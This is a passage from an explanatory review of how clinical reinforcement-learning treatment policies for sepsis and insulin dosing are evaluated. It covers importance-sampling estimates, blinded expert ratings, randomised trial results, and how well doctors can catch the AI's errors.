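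The researchers made these interpretations themselves, with clinical colleagues. Neither these clinicians nor the HIV specialists who tried PolicyExplainer were tested on a task with a known right answer. Hindsight, which After-Action Review tries to prevent, could also have influenced the interpretations. A simple test would be to replace the recommendations in a few regions with bad ones and ask outside doctors to find them.

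Restricting the policy to common treatments makes it safer, since it can't recommend something that doctors hardly ever try. But if nearly all doctors make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so there is no decision region and the policy repeats the mistake. The chart also omits doses, which were the source of the danger in Festor's experiment.

### Checking the evidence behind a policy's score

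Before a trial, researchers usually estimate how well a treatment policy would do from old records. The difficulty is that past doctors followed their own judgement. *Weighted importance sampling* deals with this by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. A patient's weight is

w = ∏ π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where the product runs over all the decisions in the patient's record, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and b(a | s) is the probability that a doctor would.

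Suppose a policy always recommends one treatment, and doctors give that treatment half the time. After ten decisions, a patient who received the recommended treatment every time has a weight of 2^10, or 1,024, and everyone else has a weight of zero. Only about one patient in 1,024 will have received it every time, so a database of 7,000 patients would contain about seven, and the policy's score would depend entirely on their outcomes. Researchers reduce this effect, for example by capping the largest weights, but a few patients can still largely determine the score.

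Gottesman and colleagues (2020) proposed showing experts the records that most affect a policy's estimated value. A doctor might notice that one of the seven patients had a mistyped blood pressure, or survived because of an operation that the database doesn't mention. This is much less work than inspecting the policy, and it makes good use of medical knowledge. But it only checks the evidence for the policy, so even if the doctor finds nothing wrong with the seven records, the policy could still recommend a dangerous dose for a kind of patient who isn't among them.

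Averages can hide weak spots here as well. Sivaraman et al. (2026) scored their model on the records of 6,928 patients, counting survival as 15 and death as −15. Overall, following the model's advice scored 2.97 points higher than what the doctors had done. For patients with abnormal results in at least five organ systems or types of test, it scored 2.98 points lower. That lower score could be due to chance, but the drop in benefit relative to other patients was statistically significant. The model therefore seemed to help least with complicated patients, for whom doctors are most likely to want advice.

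### Expert ratings of insulin doses

Expert opinion is easier to compare with results in diabetes, because blood sugar responds to insulin within hours. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents RL-DITR, a policy that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It learned both by imitating doctors and by trying doses on a model of how patients' blood sugar changes.

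In one test, the policy and 15 doctors recommended doses for the same 40 patients, and a panel of experts supplied the reference doses. The policy was off by an average of 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. Experts who didn't know which plans came from the AI then rated the plans for effectiveness, safety and acceptability, and their ratings put the policy and the three groups of doctors in the same order. In a separate review, three experts compared the AI's plans with those of the patients' own doctors. They preferred the AI's plan in 64.2% of cases, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

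Blinding is a strength here. In the sepsis think-aloud study, clinicians knew which advice came from a machine, and some may have judged it more harshly or more kindly for that reason. Repeating the review showed that the panel's overall preference was stable. But the article doesn't mention any deliberately dangerous plans among those rated, so the ratings can't show how reliably the experts would have caught one.

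The test is also limited because it scores policies by how close their doses are to doctors' doses, which favors a policy that learned by imitating doctors. A policy that dosed every patient perfectly would have ranked last if its doses differed from the panel's by an average of two units.

Patient outcomes can settle this question when opinions can't. RL-DITR's developers first tried it on 16 patients, whose average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre over five days. There was no comparison group, and patients in hospital for diabetes treatment might have improved anyway. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) then reported a randomised trial of the system with 149 patients in three hospitals. Patients whose insulin followed the system's recommendations had blood sugar in the target range 76.4% of the time,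 compared with 73.6% for those treated by senior physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the system to 8.0 points better. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the system no worse than the physicians if the interval ruled out its being more than six points worse, which it did.

The trial provides little evidence of how well doctors can judge the advice. They reviewed the recommendations on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%). That rate could reflect excellent judgement if nearly all the recommendations were good, but a doctor who approved everything without reading it would have produced almost the same figure. Researchers would need to know which recommendations were bad to tell these explanations apart.

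The trial doesn't rule out rare harm either. No patient in either group had a blood sugar reading below 40 milligrams per decilitre, the trial's threshold for severe hypoglycaemia, but by the rule of three, zero cases among the 75 patients in the AI group is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%. The trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease and those who had surgery during their stay, so it didn't test the system on many of the patients who are hardest to dose.

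*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, covers both advisory tools like the one Ying and colleagues tested and closed-loop systems, which adjust insulin automatically. Doctors can't check each dose before a closed-loop system gives it, so any expert judgement of the policy has to come before use or from later monitoring.

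### An error or an improvement

Hospitals would gain little from a treatment policy that always agreed with their doctors, except perhaps speed. To improve on current practice, a policy must sometimes recommend something different, but a faulty policy does that too. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The system may give better results on average, but a doctor who sees a surprising dose can't tell whether it is an improvement or a mistake.

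Suppose a hypothetical policy disagrees with a doctor in 100 cases. Its choice is better than hers in 60 and worse by the same amount in 40. If she always overrules the policy, she gains nothing. If she always follows it, the net gain is 20 cases. If she stops good and bad advice at the rates in Festor's experiment, she accepts about 43 of the improvements and seven of the errors, for a net gain of 36. But those rates apply to extreme errors. If she can't tell moderate errors from improvements and stops half of each, the net gain is only 10, which is less than if she always followed the policy.

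If each error does five times as much harm as an improvement does good, following every recommendation leads to a net loss equivalent to 140 cases. A doctor with the rates from the experiment would still achieve a small net gain, equivalent to about nine cases. This is a good argument for having doctors check for extreme doses, even if they can't judge finer differences.

Asking more experts doesn't resolve the dilemma. A panel can establish that most specialists consider a dose dangerous, as the intensive-care specialists who checked Festor's scenarios did. That is probably enough for a massive overdose, but for a moderate departure from practice, the panel's verdict mainly reflects current practice. Members who learned from the same guidelines may all make the same mistake, and when members disagree, as the sepsis panel often did, the majority view is a weak basis for calling a different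 view an error.

Old patient records don't resolve this either. The further a recommendation departs from usual practice, the fewer past patients received it, and the less reliable the estimate of its value. Zhang and colleagues note that policies trained on such records tend to overestimate the value of treatments that doctors have rarely tried. Doctors also have little experience with these treatments, because so few patients have received them.

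The remaining option is to run trials, which is much easier for insulin than for sepsis. Ying and colleagues could plan a trial with only 142 patients because blood sugar is easy to measure and changes quickly. In sepsis, the most important outcome is survival. If 20% of patients die under current treatment and a better policy would reduce this to 18%, a standard trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
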